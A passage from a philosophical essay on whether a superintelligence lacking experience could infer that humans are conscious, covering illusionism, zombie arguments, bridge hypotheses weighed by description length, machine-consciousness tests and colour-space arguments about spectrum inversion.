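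The paper also concludes that nobody can be mistaken about their own experiences. It relies on Kammerer's theory that someone has an illusion of a thing when they are in the mental state that correctly perceiving it would produce, but the thing isn't there. An illusion of pain would then be impossible, because anyone in that state would be in pain.

Muehlhauser doesn't think the program is a compelling answer to critics who say that illusionists leave out the details. He also doesn't think it is close to being something whose welfare matters. He had hoped to show that programmers could keep adding mechanisms until researchers struggled to name a feature of human consciousness that the program lacked. He concluded that three or even five mechanisms wouldn't show this, and that the work would take more effort than he had expected. Shlegeris adds that the program's logic couldn't express some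 human intuitions, such as that two people could question each other forever without finding out whether they experience colours the same way.

The claim about illusions isn't very impressive, since it follows from a theory Shlegeris wrote into the program. The program's ignorance of its own colours is more interesting because it comes from how information flows through the program, although nothing in the design makes the program find this ignorance strange.

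A superintelligence could look in the program's memory and find the number 20. An illusionist can say that Ruth is in the same position as the program, and that what she can't put into words is a fact about her brain that the superintelligence already knows. A realist will reply that knowing the number isn't knowing what blue looks like.

### The stuck gauge

A fuel gauge that always points to "full" gives a driver no reason to think there is petrol in the tank. Illusionists can argue that our conviction that we have phenomenal experience is like this gauge. Chalmers sets out the argument as follows:

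1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify our confidence in consciousness once we had explained away all our intuitions about it. He thinks any answer would need extravagant metaphysics, such as a separate mental substance, and that it is much simpler to conclude that there is nothing further to explain. People have made similar arguments about belief in gods. Dennett compares consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which help the user even though the machine contains no little folders.

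Some illusionists say only that experience isn't quite what it seems, for example that it seems non-physical but is physical. Chalmers argues that this won't dissolve the hard problem, because we would still want to know why certain physical processes feel like something. To dissolve it, illusionists have to say that nobody feels pain in the ordinary sense. They can still say that people's brains register injuries and that people try to avoid them.

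### Knowing that it hurts

Chalmers thinks this sort of illusionism is false because people obviously feel pain. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts he will find this obvious. He agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not his conviction that he is in pain.

Someone with a headache may have good enough reason, from feeling it, to believe that explaining why people say they are conscious leaves something out. A superintelligence without experiences would have only Chalmers's conviction that something is left out, and it would already have explained why he has that conviction.

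Realists can add that Ruth doesn't infer that she is having an experience from evidence such as hearing herself say that the sky looks blue. If she is directly acquainted with the experience, her belief that she is having it may be justified whatever caused the belief. But zombie Ruth would also claim to be acquainted with her experiences, so realists need to say what acquaintance is. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) defends a view based on acquaintance but says it is still unclear how our acquaintance with the contents of experience could serve as data for a theory of consciousness.

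In the debunking argument, "independent" has to mean that experience is neither a cause nor a part of the processes that lead people to believe they are conscious. It isn't enough for an explanation of the belief to leave out the word "experience". A neuroscientist could explain your belief that there is a table in the room by describing only your brain, but this wouldn't make the belief unjustified, because the table caused the brain activity. Similarly, a physicist could describe the table's atoms without using the word "table", but the atoms would still make up a table. Physicalists who think Ruth's experience *is* one of the processes that lead to her belief can reject the first premise, and so can Russellian monists, who think experience belongs to whatever carries out those processes.

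Property dualists who think experiences have no effects can't use this reply. They can say that laws of nature make Ruth's remarks match her experience. But if the laws had been different, she would have said the same things and been wrong, so it looks like luck that she is right. Chalmers thinks some of this luck remains even if experience causes her remarks, because something else could apparently have caused them instead. He says that neither realists nor illusionists have a truly satisfactory answer to the charge that their view is absurd.

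### Testing the bridges

Explaining why people say they are conscious could at least help realists choose between bridge hypotheses. Chalmers argues that if a mechanism is the basis of consciousness, it should play a central role in producing our judgements about consciousness, because otherwise it would be very strange for those judgements to be accurate.

He applies this to integrated information theory, which says that consciousness depends on how much a system integrates information. According to the theory, for any highly integrated system there could be a simulation that carries out the same computation with no integration at all. The simulation would make the same remarks about consciousness, so integration doesn't seem to explain them. This is some reason to doubt the theory, but it doesn't refute it.

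A superintelligence could run this check on every bridge hypothesis, since it would know exactly what produced each remark. But the check assumes that people's judgements about their experiences are roughly right. It therefore can't rule out the null bridge, the hypothesis that there are no experiences, because under that hypothesis those judgements are wrong. White (2020) argues more generally in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that work on the meta-problem probably won't make the hard problem easier.

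### The listener caught listening

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the superintelligence would find consciousness by finding what causes people to say they are conscious. He suggests that people find zombies easy to imagine because they picture consciousness as a silent listener who hears the voice in their head. When you find the orange juice gone, the voice says, "Darn, I'm out of orange juice," and it seems the voice could say this even if nobody were listening.

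Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zombies! Zombies?*, asks you to close your eyes and concentrate on your own awareness. Soon the voice says something like "I am aware that I am aware", and you can say it aloud. The listener seems to have affected the voice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. My awareness seems to cause my thought that I am aware, which causes me to say so.
2. If the word "consciousness" means anything, it refers to this awareness, or to whatever makes me say I have it.
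3. The zombie world contains every cause of everything that anybody could observe, including my saying so.
4. So the zombie world contains consciousness, which contradicts its definition.

If this is right, the superintelligence could deduce that zombie Ruth is impossible. Most of us don't notice a contradiction in the idea of her, but Yudkowsky points out that contradictions can be very hard to find even among simple logical formulas.

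Dualists who think experience affects the brain can accept the first two steps but deny that physics is closed. If they are right, people in a world without experience would soon write less about it. Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view but thinks it is simpler than the view that experience exists but does nothing. Russellian monists can deny the third step, because a physical duplicate of our world might share its structure but not the properties that underlie that structure and do the causing.

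Chalmers denies the second step. In a passage quoted by Yudkowsky, he accepts that whatever explains his zombie twin's claims about consciousness also explains his own, and calls this "at once delightful and disturbing". But he doesn't think "consciousness" means "whatever causes talk about consciousness". Ruth's concept of her experience picks it out by what it is like to have. Chalmers says that anyone who accepts consciousness only in the sense of whatever causes the reports is really an illusionist.

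This seems right about what the word means. Something makes the 2017 program report colours it can't describe, and hardly anybody would call that cause experience just because it has this effect. But if experience isn't what causes people to talk about it, Chalmers faces the same coincidence that was a problem for the property dualists. Yudkowsky's argument works better as an objection to the view that experience has no effects than as a deduction of experience from physics.

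### What would a zombie say about a rose?

If beings without experience would never say they are conscious, saying so would be strong evidence of experience. In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, Alexander (2025) argues that they would say it. He imagines zombies with all our abilities and tries to derive their reports of experience rather than assume them.

Suppose a zombie looks at a rose, says it is red, and is asked how it knows. Alexander thinks it would have to say that it had received some visual information and examined it. It couldn't describe its photoreceptors, since it may belong to a tribe that has never heard of the brain. Nor would it say that its mouth just moved, because it can tell speaking from a spasm, as people can. The information must be detailed enough for the zombie to draw the petals and the bend of the stem, so Alexander thinks it is probably laid out like a picture.

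He then asks how each point in the picture conveys its colour. If you saw a grid of printed colour codes for a tenth of a second, you couldn't say what it showed, but you can often recognise a scene in that time. So he concludes that each point must give the zombie an immediate sense of its colour, which the zombie can't break down any further. He can't see how reporting this would differ from reporting the redness of red.

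The example of the grid shows only that people are slow at reading digits. A brain could store colours as numbers and use them quickly, as the 2017 program does. The argument works better if the part of the zombie that talks has no access to those numbers. The zombie would then call red simple and indescribable, but it might only be talking about the rose. To explain why it would wonder about its *experience* of the rose, we need a further idea, such as Pereboom's proposal that introspection labels mental states the way vision labels surfaces.

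Alexander isn't sure what his argument shows. It helps those who think experience has no effects, since they need another explanation of why people say they are conscious, but it leaves them with the coincidence that what people say matches their experience. He thinks it may help illusionists most, though he doesn't think they have explained why there so obviously seems to be somebody there to appreciate the red.

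### A machine that had never heard of consciousness

One could try to find out whether a machine would come up with the idea of consciousness on its own. Polger and Flanagan (1995) discuss a related claim by the philosopher Todd Moody, who thought that zombies who grew up among us might learn to talk about consciousness, but that a world containing only zombies could never have started such talk. Dennett replied that if zombies behave exactly as we do, they must be just as likely to develop the vocabulary.

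Dennett is right about exact duplicates, but a machine needn't duplicate anyone. In 2017, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test for machine consciousness based on increasingly demanding conversations. In an easy version, testers check whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts. In the hardest, they check whether it comes up with ideas about consciousness without getting them from us, so they must keep it away from what people have said on the subject. Yudkowsky explains why this matters with the example of an AI that has learned from a thousand amateurs' conversations about consciousness. It might sound as sensible as they do, but it would only be imitating them.

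Keeping a machine ignorant in this way would be difficult. We would have to remove words like "feel", "hurt" and "seem", along with most novels, and the machine might then lack the language to tell us what it had discovered. Failing the test wouldn't show much either, since babies presumably have experiences but don't raise questions about consciousness.

Passing such a test is also hard to interpret. In 1987, Chalmers argued that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and find this puzzling. He took that as a reason to think machines could be conscious, but an illusionist could accept the prediction and conclude that the puzzlement doesn't require experience. Chalmers now advises caution about these tests if very simple systems keep reproducing parts of what we say about consciousness, as the 2017 program does.

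David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel objected in 2021 that the test won't convince the people who need it. Someone who thinks a machine's material is a reason to doubt that it has experiences, however well it behaves, will still have that doubt when a machine passes. The superintelligence wouldn't need the test, since it could work out from the machine's circuits what the machine would say and why.

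## Would a reasoner without experience conclude that others have it?

A reasoner without experience would expect people to insist that they are conscious, but it would probably have no good reason to believe them. The null bridge, on which no physical state comes with any experience, fits everything the reasoner could observe. It also looks simpler than any bridge on which Ruth has an experience of blue. To conclude that she has one, the reasoner would need either a deduction from P that rules out the null bridge or a bridge prior that favours experience.

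### A guess from a billion light years away

In November 2025, a writer on LessWrong imagined an unconscious superintelligence a billion light years away that is asked to guess whether there is something it is like to be any entity anywhere. The writer put the chance that it would say yes at zero.

Lopez, who wrote *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, replied that a superintelligence with any interest in aliens would think hard about what sorts of minds evolve. It would see why such minds might form the idea of experience, apply it to themselves, and find it mysterious and important. Lopez thought that for a superintelligence, thinking about something is almost as good as observing it.

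The writer granted that evolution might produce creatures that act as conscious beings do, but wanted to know why consciousness is possible at all. They couldn't imagine an argument that would persuade a reasoner with no idea that consciousness existed, short of showing it some conscious beings. It is hard to see how even that would help, because a superintelligence shown Ruth would see a body, a brain and some behaviour, all of which are already in P.

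The writer also conceded that since our universe contains consciousness, there must be some explanation of it, and the superintelligence would probably find it. If so, zero is too low. It may be right for the explanations people have thought of so far, but an ideal reasoner could think of others.

Rafael Harth's *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness* sorts people who discuss consciousness into two camps. Camp 1 expects a physical or functional account to cover everything. Camp 2 thinks experience exists in some fundamental way and needs explaining, even if nothing operates outside the laws of physics. A critic in the discussion thought Lopez was in Camp 1, because people in that camp would be satisfied once the superintelligence had predicted what the aliens believe. Lopez claimed to be in Camp 2 but didn't find experience very mysterious.

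Lopez added that the superintelligence could describe, in broad terms, the properties the aliens would claim to have. It might think the claims were nonsense and still follow the reasoning. That is less than the writer was asking for, since an anthropologist can learn exactly what a village believes about its ghosts without believing in them.

The critic then raised Chalmers's dilemma about phenomenal concepts. Suppose having such concepts just means needing Lopez's 1st person logic when reasoning about one's own states. Zombies would need it too, so the concepts wouldn't explain experience. Lopez could answer that anything able to use this logic is conscious. But the superintelligence uses it to reason about its own sensors, so it would be conscious too, and we would need a different example of a reasoner without experiences.

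Lopez rejected the dilemma as the critic had described it. Lopez held that first-person logic applies trivially to zombies, and that phenomenal experiences are a special kind of first-person state. Lopez didn't claim to know what makes them special, but expected it to be some complicated structure that would correspond predictably to a physical explanation of consciousness.

The critic granted that the superintelligence could have every functional concept and could even notice something like the hard problem in its own case. But the critic saw no reason for it to attribute an additional property to the aliens, since a sophisticated self-model would explain why they talk as they do.

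Lopez made a stronger claim, that the superintelligence could simulate people in enough detail to extract their phenomenal concepts, then change itself to have the experiences. It would have a motive to do so, because experience matters so much to people that nobody could understand their values without it. The critic replied that a simulation shows only how one physical state leads to the next, which is the limitation the structure-and-dynamics argument relies on. Lopez agreed that the simulation needs a bridge, but held that any agent has a bridge prior and that a simple one would be enough to find experience. The critic responded that the simplest bridge for a mind with no experiences to explain is the null one.

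### Two different bridges

Lopez objected that a null bridge wouldn't explain the superintelligence's own sensor data. This is true of the bridge Cai needed to predict its colours, which runs from a model of the world to an observer's data. But the critic meant a bridge from physical states to phenomenal experience, and a null bridge of that kind wouldn't change the superintelligence's predictions about its data.

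Lopez and the critic were each right about one bridge, but they disagreed about whether a reasoner that has the bridge to data needs anything more to reach experience. Lopez thought that, just as a superintelligence can understand a cell that isn't part of it, it could understand a kind of first-person state it had never been in. The critic replied that it would understand only the state's structure, which always belongs to the third-person description.

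Lopez denied that it always does. "I always see blue right after I see red" states a pattern, but it doesn't mean the same as "this environment has a red light followed by a blue one", because the speaker might be somewhere else. This is a good reply to the critic, but it doesn't show that the superintelligence could deduce experience, because a robot with two light sensors could correctly apply the first sentence to itself without feeling anything.

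Lopez also sketched what the special structure might be. Roughly, a conscious mind observes that it has a self for which *what it is like to see red* implies *seeing red*. Lopez compared "what it is like" to the box in Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. There, □*p* means that a formal system can prove *p*, and the theorem says that if the system can prove "□*p* implies *p*", then it can prove *p*:

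□(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*.

If *p* is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Lopez thought that similar self-reference might make experience as elusive as it seems.

Taken literally, the comparison has an implausible consequence. If "what it is like" obeyed Löb's theorem, anybody who met Lopez's condition for red would be experiencing red, even with their eyes shut. Lopez had offered the idea as speculative and off the cuff, so it may be unfair to take it literally. The critic thought it might help explain why talk about experience is so tricky, but not why experience exists.

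Lopez couldn't tell what sort of thing the critic's Q was supposed to be, and suspected that if the critic was right about it, Lopez had no access to it. The critic would presumably say that Lopez has experiences but misdescribes them. An illusionist would say that Lopez's description is correct and applies to everyone else too.

The critic's own view is also a problem, because it seems to imply that a superintelligence with sensors would have experiences after all. The critic leaned towards Russellian monism, with about 60% confidence, and held that on this view any first-person state is phenomenal. A superintelligence with sensors has first-person states in Lopez's sense, and it consists of the same kinds of particles as we do. Diacoumis, who defends Russellian monism in other LessWrong comments, can avoid this implication. On his version, a system consciously experiences a quality only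 if it represents that quality and meets some further conditions, which he leaves to cognitive science. A superintelligence could fail to meet those conditions.

### Two hundred bits

An invented example shows how much depends on the reasoner's evidence. Let B be a bridge that assigns experiences to human brain states, and suppose its description is 200 bits longer than the null bridge's. Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so before any evidence

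Pr(B) / Pr(null) = 2⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 / (1.6 × 10⁶⁰).

The first reasoner has no experiences. Its data, D, include everything anybody has ever said about consciousness. If physics is causally closed, D follows from the physics whichever bridge is true, so both hypotheses give D the same probability and the odds stay where they were:

Pr(B | D) / Pr(null | D) = 2⁻²⁰⁰ × 1.

For this reasoner, B is like 200 bits of code that calculate something and never print it. Deleting them shortens the program without changing its output.

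The second reasoner has an experience of blue, E. Under the null bridge there are no experiences, so Pr(E | null) = 0, and E rules out the null bridge. The reasoner would prefer B to the null bridge even if B were two million bits longer, provided B gave E a nonzero probability. It still has to choose between B and other bridges that allow for E.

The zero matters a great deal. Suppose the second reasoner's evidence is only its conviction that it is having an experience, and let ε be the chance that it would be just as convinced if the null bridge were true. If B makes the conviction certain, the odds become

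2⁻²⁰⁰ / ε,

and B comes out ahead only if ε is smaller than 2⁻²⁰⁰. Even if the reasoner were wrong about such things only once in a trillion times, the null bridge would still win easily. So the second reasoner has to treat the experience itself as its evidence, as Chalmers does when somebody tries to debunk his belief that he is in pain. Illusionists think the conviction is all the evidence anyone has, and would say that the second reasoner is no better off than the first.

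The first reasoner's odds are also less hopeless than they look, because they concern only one bridge. There may be many others on which somebody has experiences. Suppose the reasoner writes the null bridge as the single digit 0, and every other bridge as a 1 followed by 200 more digits. There are 2²⁰⁰ of these longer descriptions. If each one specifies a different bridge to experience, each has a weight of 2⁻²⁰¹, and together they have a weight of

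2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰¹ = 1/2,

which is exactly the weight of the null bridge. The reasoner would then be undecided about whether anybody has experiences, and would have almost no idea which experiences they were.

The critic's argument therefore works only if most of the 200 bits are needed to define experience in a language that has no word for it. Every bridge except the null one then needs those bits, so the total weight of these bridges stays tiny. If most of the bits instead specify which physical states go with which experiences, there are a great many other ways to match them up, and the weights of all these bridges add up to a total that is no longer tiny.

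### Can experience come free?

An identity theorist, who thinks that experiences are brain states, may object to penalizing B at all. If Ruth's experience of blue *is* state N of her visual cortex, then having the brain state is enough to have the experience, and B doesn't add a law of nature or a new kind of thing.

If we set B's extra description length to zero, the odds are 2⁰ = 1, so the reasoner gives B and the null bridge equal probability and still hasn't concluded that Ruth has experiences. The identity theorist wants to rule out the null bridge, because if the experience is state N, nobody could be in state N without having it.

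But the bits measure how long it takes to state a hypothesis, not how many things exist if it is true. To state the identity, the reasoner has to pick out state N from the other states of Ruth's brain and an experience of blue from other experiences. Someone who identified N with an experience of yellow would believe in no more things than someone who identified it with blue, but at most one of them can be right.

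People usually defend identity claims by saying that they make the world simpler. A detective who learns that the burglar is the neighbour has one fewer person to account for. But if nobody has reported a burglary, supposing that the neighbour is a burglar simplifies nothing. The second reasoner is like the detective, because it has both an experience and a brain state to account for and can simplify by treating them as one thing. The first reasoner knows only about brain states, so it has nothing else to identify them with.

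A priori physicalists can legitimately set the penalty at zero, because they think the null bridge contradicts P. An ideal reasoner would then discard it without weighing anything. But this assumes that experience can be deduced from P. A posteriori physicalists deny this, so they can't give the first reasoner the identity without a penalty.

### Reports, testimony and self-experiment

People's reports could be evidence for the first reasoner if experiences interfered with physics. Suppose physics alone gives one of Ruth's remarks about the sky a probability of 1/1024, but a bridge on which her experience affects her neurons makes the remark certain. The remark would then provide 10 bits of evidence for that bridge, because 2¹⁰ = 1024, and 20 such independent remarks would offset a 200-bit handicap.

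The remarks would still favour experience only over hypotheses in which nothing outside physics affects physical events. A hypothesis in which an influence from outside physics pushed the neurons in the same way, but felt like nothing, would predict the remarks equally well and might have a shorter description. So the reasoner would have good evidence that physics was incomplete, but much weaker evidence that anybody felt anything.

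If physics is closed, reports don't help the first reasoner. In *All of James Diacoumis's Comments + Replies*, Diacoumis considers the argument that a machine's behaviour can't be evidence of consciousness because the machine would behave the same way without it. He replies that the same is true of humans, given a fixed brain state and fixed inputs, yet we generally accept their behaviour as evidence. This is a good reason not to hold machines to a special standard. But we interpret other people's behaviour in light of our own experience, and a reasoner without experience could accept the comparison and conclude that human behaviour isn't evidence either.

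The reasoner can check Ruth's testimony about ordinary matters, such as where she left her keys or whether it is raining, against P. It can find the keys there and trace how their position led to her belief. It can't find her experience in P in the same way unless it already accepts a bridge. Ruth is right about most ordinary matters, which gives the reasoner some reason to think she is honest and observant. Perhaps it could therefore trust her when she says she has experience, but a zombie with the same brain would have the same record.

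TAG, one of Diacoumis's critics, objects that language models may only be copying their claims to be conscious from their training text. The superintelligence could check this, but even if a machine had come up with the claim on its own, the null bridge would still be compatible with everything the machine did.

Lopez also suggested that the superintelligence could change itself. If it acquired an experience, it would become a reasoner of the second kind and could discard the null bridge. But it would have to make the change without evidence that an experience would result. It could predict that it would announce an experience once it had copied enough of Ruth's brain, but it would make the same prediction on either bridge.

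The superintelligence also couldn't keep all of its evidence once it reversed the changes. Suppose it has the experience, writes "I have now seen blue, and it is like something" in its log, and then removes the equipment that made the experience possible. It now has a log entry and a disposition to believe it, and it could have predicted both without assuming that it had ever had an experience. It is therefore relying on testimony again, this time from its past self. The experiment would convince it only if it kept some of the changes, or at least the ability to remember the experience as we do.

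### Telling a machine which state is pain

So far the reasoner has been able to state B, even if it had no reason to believe it. Mitchell Porter argues in *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* that a purely computational reasoner couldn't state B by itself. Such a reasoner looks for the smallest state machine that could have produced its data. A state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them, and its description identifies each state only by its place in the network of causes and effects. In Porter's example, the reasoner correctly works out that X was probably caused by Y, which was caused by Z, but it doesn't know that X is somebody's knowledge of existence, Y is their experience of existence, and Z is existence itself.

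One commenter compared this to saying that we don't fully understand circuit design because it can't account for Java classes, the units programmers use to organise their code. But an ideal reasoner that knew what every transistor did could find the classes, since they are patterns in how the machine runs. Porter claims that experience is more than a pattern of that sort, so the comparison will persuade only functionalists, who already reject that claim.

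Another commenter suggested that an AI could search through all possible accounts of what exists, at random if necessary, until it reached the one humans have. Porter partly agreed. If programmers gave an AI an axiom saying which states have which feelings, it could reach conclusions nobody had thought of. It might tell us what kind of machine could feel "meta-meta-pain", which no human has felt or imagined, but which one could define by combining simpler mental states. Somebody would first have to tell it that state X is pain, however, and even then, Porter said, it wouldn't really know that to be in X is to feel pain.

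A long enough random search might well turn up the hypothesis that X is pain, if the AI's language could express it. It would also turn up the hypotheses that X is pleasure and that X is nothing, and the AI's data wouldn't favour any of them. It therefore matters who tells the AI which states hurt. Porter worries less about programmers building in the wrong physics, because the AI can compare rival physical models and see which does better. No such comparison will reveal a built-in mistake about which states hurt.

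Pearce (2020) goes further in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, saying that sentience is "literally inconceivable to a digital zombie", meaning an intelligent program without experiences. Creatures with some experiences can try unfamiliar ones and reason about what they find, but Pearce thinks no algorithm could take a system from having no experiences to understanding them. He doubts that a system without experiences should be called generally intelligent, any more than a person inherently unable to grasp basic arithmetic should be.

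Pearce's word "inconceivable" is too strong if Ball and Tye are right that we can borrow concepts of experience from other speakers. In that case, a digital zombie that had talked to people could wonder whether those people had what they called experiences. Whether this counts as conceiving of sentience depends on how much understanding Pearce requires.

Pearce also says that a zombie can't know it is a zombie, and he seems to be right. A reasoner with an experience has evidence that it has one, but a reasoner without any can't notice that they are missing. If such a reasoner's bridge prior happened to favour functionalism, and functionalism were false, it would correctly conclude that Ruth was conscious, then apply the same bridge to itself and wrongly conclude that it was conscious too.

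Pearce thinks that consciousness somehow causes us to ask questions about it, and conjectures that our minds depend on the quantum-mechanical properties of matter. If he is right, the superintelligence would find the cause of our questions in P. But on his view, it could describe that cause in complete physical detail without knowing that the cause felt like anything.

### A sample of one

The second reasoner knows that at least one thing in the world has experiences, but it still has to decide whether Ruth does. One of Porter's commenters pointed out that he assumed other people have qualia while denying them to some possible machines, and asked what rules he was using.

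One case can be enough when exceptions take many bits to specify. Suppose the reasoner is one of about eight billion humans and has found that state N comes with an experience of blue in its own brain. It compares two bridges: one where N comes with blue in everybody, and one where N comes with blue in this person and with nothing in anybody else. Picking out one person from eight billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The second bridge is longer by roughly that much, so it gets about one 8.6-billionth of the first bridge's weight.

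This explains why it seems so unreasonable to think that you are the only conscious person, even though you have never felt anybody else's headache. But the calculation assumes that the reasoner describes people without taking any one person's point of view. In a language with a short word for "me", the second bridge might take only a few more bits to state than the first.

The reasoner's own experience may also be a biased sample. Suppose only one person in a hundred had experiences. Each of them would notice their own, reason in the same way, and wrongly conclude that everyone had them. The other ninety-nine would say the same things without having any experience to start from. If the reasoner thinks of itself as a person picked at random, it is 100 times as likely to find that it has experiences if everybody has them as if only one in a hundred does, which favours the general rule. If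 it thinks it could only have been somebody with experiences, the finding is equally likely either way, and it can rely only on simplicity. Physics doesn't supply the principle needed to choose between these assumptions, just as it doesn't supply the one needed to answer Freya's question about which room she will wake up in.

Other exceptions take far fewer bits to specify than "only me". "Only in human brains" or "only in living cells" might add a few bits, and three more bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by only a factor of eight. The reasoner could therefore be nearly certain about Ruth and still quite unsure about Levine's aliens with hydraulic nerves.

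Porter would make an exception for ordinary computers. He suspects that a conscious mind is a single physical thing, perhaps a mass of entangled electrons somewhere in the brain, and that the same state machine running on billions of separate parts would be something different. The commenter called this gerrymandered, because the separate parts would produce all the outward evidence of experience that anyone else could normally have, and Porter would still deny that anyone was having an experience. Entanglement does look like an extra condition, which takes extra bits to specify, but functionalists also need extra bits to define computation.

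TAG points out that when we judge other people to be conscious, they resemble us in both behaviour and biology, and it isn't obvious how much each resemblance supports that judgement. The second reasoner can't find out by examining its own case, where the two always come together. If it were a conscious superintelligence made of silicon, it would know that silicon could support an experience of blue, but it would have to decide whether Ruth's brain tissue could too.

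## How much of an experience can be recovered from its structure?

Given that Ruth has experiences, a superintelligence could probably work out much of their structure, for example that orange looks more like red to her than like blue. But unless structure is all there is to an experience, the superintelligence still wouldn't know what any colour looks like.

### A map of colours

A quality space is a map of experiences on which similar experiences lie close together. The best-known one arranges colour experiences by hue, brightness and saturation (how vivid a colour is). Hues form a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Greys have no hue and lie along the axis through the circle's centre.

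To draw Ruth's map, a psychologist would show her pairs of colours and ask how different they look. If *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between *x* and *y* on the map, her remark that orange is more like red than like blue becomes

*d*(orange, red) < *d*(orange, blue).

The superintelligence could calculate from P how she would answer every question, without having to show her anything. This would give it a map of her judgements. To treat this as a map of her experiences, the superintelligence would need the bridge hypothesis that her judgements about similarity are roughly right.

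### Nagel's hope

In his 1974 paper on bats, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that creatures unable to have them could understand. He expected it to leave something out, but thought it might capture structural features of perception. Nagel later objected when a writer took him to believe that we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He said that discoveries about bats' experiences were exactly the sort of thing he had hoped for.

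Lee develops the proposal in *Objective Phenomenology*. He calls a fact objective if understanding it doesn't require the capacity for any particular kind of experience. Most facts about what experiences are like are not objective in this sense. We can extend our concepts of experience a little, for example by imagining a shade of blue we have never seen, or by combining the sight of red with the sound of a trumpet. But Lee doubts that we could reach the strangest experiences of bats or octopuses this way.

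Structural concepts like number, part and distance let people understand things they haven't experienced, such as a space with a trillion dimensions. So Lee thinks that if we learned that some alien experiences had exactly the structure of human colour experiences, while others varied along seven dimensions, we would know something substantial about both. We still wouldn't know what qualities the experiences had.

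*Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary* (Atkins, 2013) looks for structure that different senses share, and compares seeing scarlet with hearing a trumpet's blare. Someone blind from birth might learn from the comparison that scarlet is intense, but seems unlikely to learn how it looks.

Understanding that a seven-dimensional space is a space of *experiences* requires the concept of experience. Lee thinks this concept is available to any creature that can have some kind of experience, but doesn't claim that a zombie could understand these structural facts. A superintelligence with no experiences would understand the geometry perfectly, but might have only a concept of experience learned from others.

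Lee also argues that the structure of experience has its own explanatory gap. Suppose we know every physical fact about a creature and have somehow learned that it is conscious. He thinks its experiences could vary along one dimension or along ten without contradicting anything we know. Ruth can sort colours by hue, saturation and brightness, which would be very odd if her experiences varied along only one dimension. This is a good reason to reject the one-dimensional hypothesis, but rejecting it on this basis is an inference from her judgements, not a deduction.

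### Swapping colours

Ruth's invert is a version of the inverted spectrum, an old thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces to John Locke. In the best-known form, one person sees strawberries the way everyone else sees grass, and sees grass the way everyone else sees strawberries.

Ross's *Spectrum Inversion* describes Ned Block's version of the thought experiment, in which surgeons swap red and green in your visual system. The next day, strawberries look green. Over the years you learn to call them red again without effort. Then you get amnesia and forget both the operation and how strawberries used to look. You now talk and think about strawberries just as you did before the operation, but it seems that they still look green to you. If so, how they look doesn't depend only on the causes and effects of your experiences.

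For a swap to leave all your similarity judgements as they were, it has to preserve every distance on the map. If *f* takes each experience to the one that replaces it, then for all *x* and *y*,

*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*).

Whether experiences can be swapped without changing the distances between them depends on the shape of the map. Suppose a creature has only three experiences. If the distances between them are 2, 3 and 4, any swap changes at least one distance. If the distances are 2, 3 and 3, two of the experiences can be swapped without changing any. If all three distances are equal, the experiences can be rearranged in any way and the distances stay the same.

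Human colour space is asymmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue. Suppose Ruth's invert, who is her physical duplicate, experiences blue when she looks at a lemon and yellow when she looks at a cornflower. The lemon should then look darker to her than the cornflower, but she says it looks lighter, as Ruth would. So either her judgements about her own experience are wrong or she isn't inverted in this way.

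According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Harrison first raised this sort of problem in 1967. C. L. Hardin returned to it in *Reinverting the spectrum* (1997). Dark blue still looks blue, whereas dark yellow looks brown or olive. Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner discuss a subtler irregularity in *Importance of hue* (2025). On a standard map based on the early stages of colour vision, people need a larger change to notice a difference in vividness than in hue. This imbalance is greater among oranges than among purples, so swapping the two would change which differences people could see.

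The psychologist Stephen Palmer argued in 1999 that reversing the order of colours in the rainbow would be detectable, but that three other transformations of colour experience might go undetected. One swaps red with green, another swaps both blue with yellow and light with dark, and the third makes all these swaps at once. Whether they would go undetected depends on how much weight we give to colour categories. Oxford University Press' *Essay 5.2 The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* points out that we call the colour halfway between red and white "pink", but have no comparable name for the one halfway between green and white. If pink stands out in experience and not just in English, swapping red with green would be detectable too.

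These asymmetries don't make an inverted duplicate of Ruth contradictory, because the duplicate could be wrong about how her experiences compare. But a reasoner that already accepts the bridge hypothesis about judgements can use them to reject most inversions. Marianna, who had seen coloured furniture but not the sky, could also use them if she had seen enough colours to draw her own map. She could line it up with other people's to find out which of her colours they see when they look at the sky, assuming that they have the same colour experiences as she does, in some order.

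A perfectly symmetrical space of experiences would leave more to find out. Suppose creatures have twelve hues, evenly spaced around a circle and otherwise alike. There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to pair one creature's hues with another's. The distances between hues alone would narrow these to 24, because the circle can be turned to any of twelve positions and also flipped over. If we could match one hue by some other means, two pairings would remain. Matching a second hue would settle the rest, unless it was directly opposite the first.

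Even a completely lopsided map doesn't exclude a more radical possibility. Perhaps Ruth's invert doesn't have our colours in a different order, but has qualities none of us has ever experienced, with the same distances between them. Palmer thought no behavioural test could distinguish such experiences from ours, a limit he called the isomorphism constraint. (Two sets are isomorphic if one can pair up their members so that all the relations match.)

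### Could the same relations hold between different qualities?

Structuralists about experience think the relations between experiences determine their quality, so these unfamiliar colours would just be our colours. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) note that scientists already identify experiences by how similar they are to others. They conclude that experiences are holistic, meaning that Ruth's experience is one of blue because of its place among all the others she could have.

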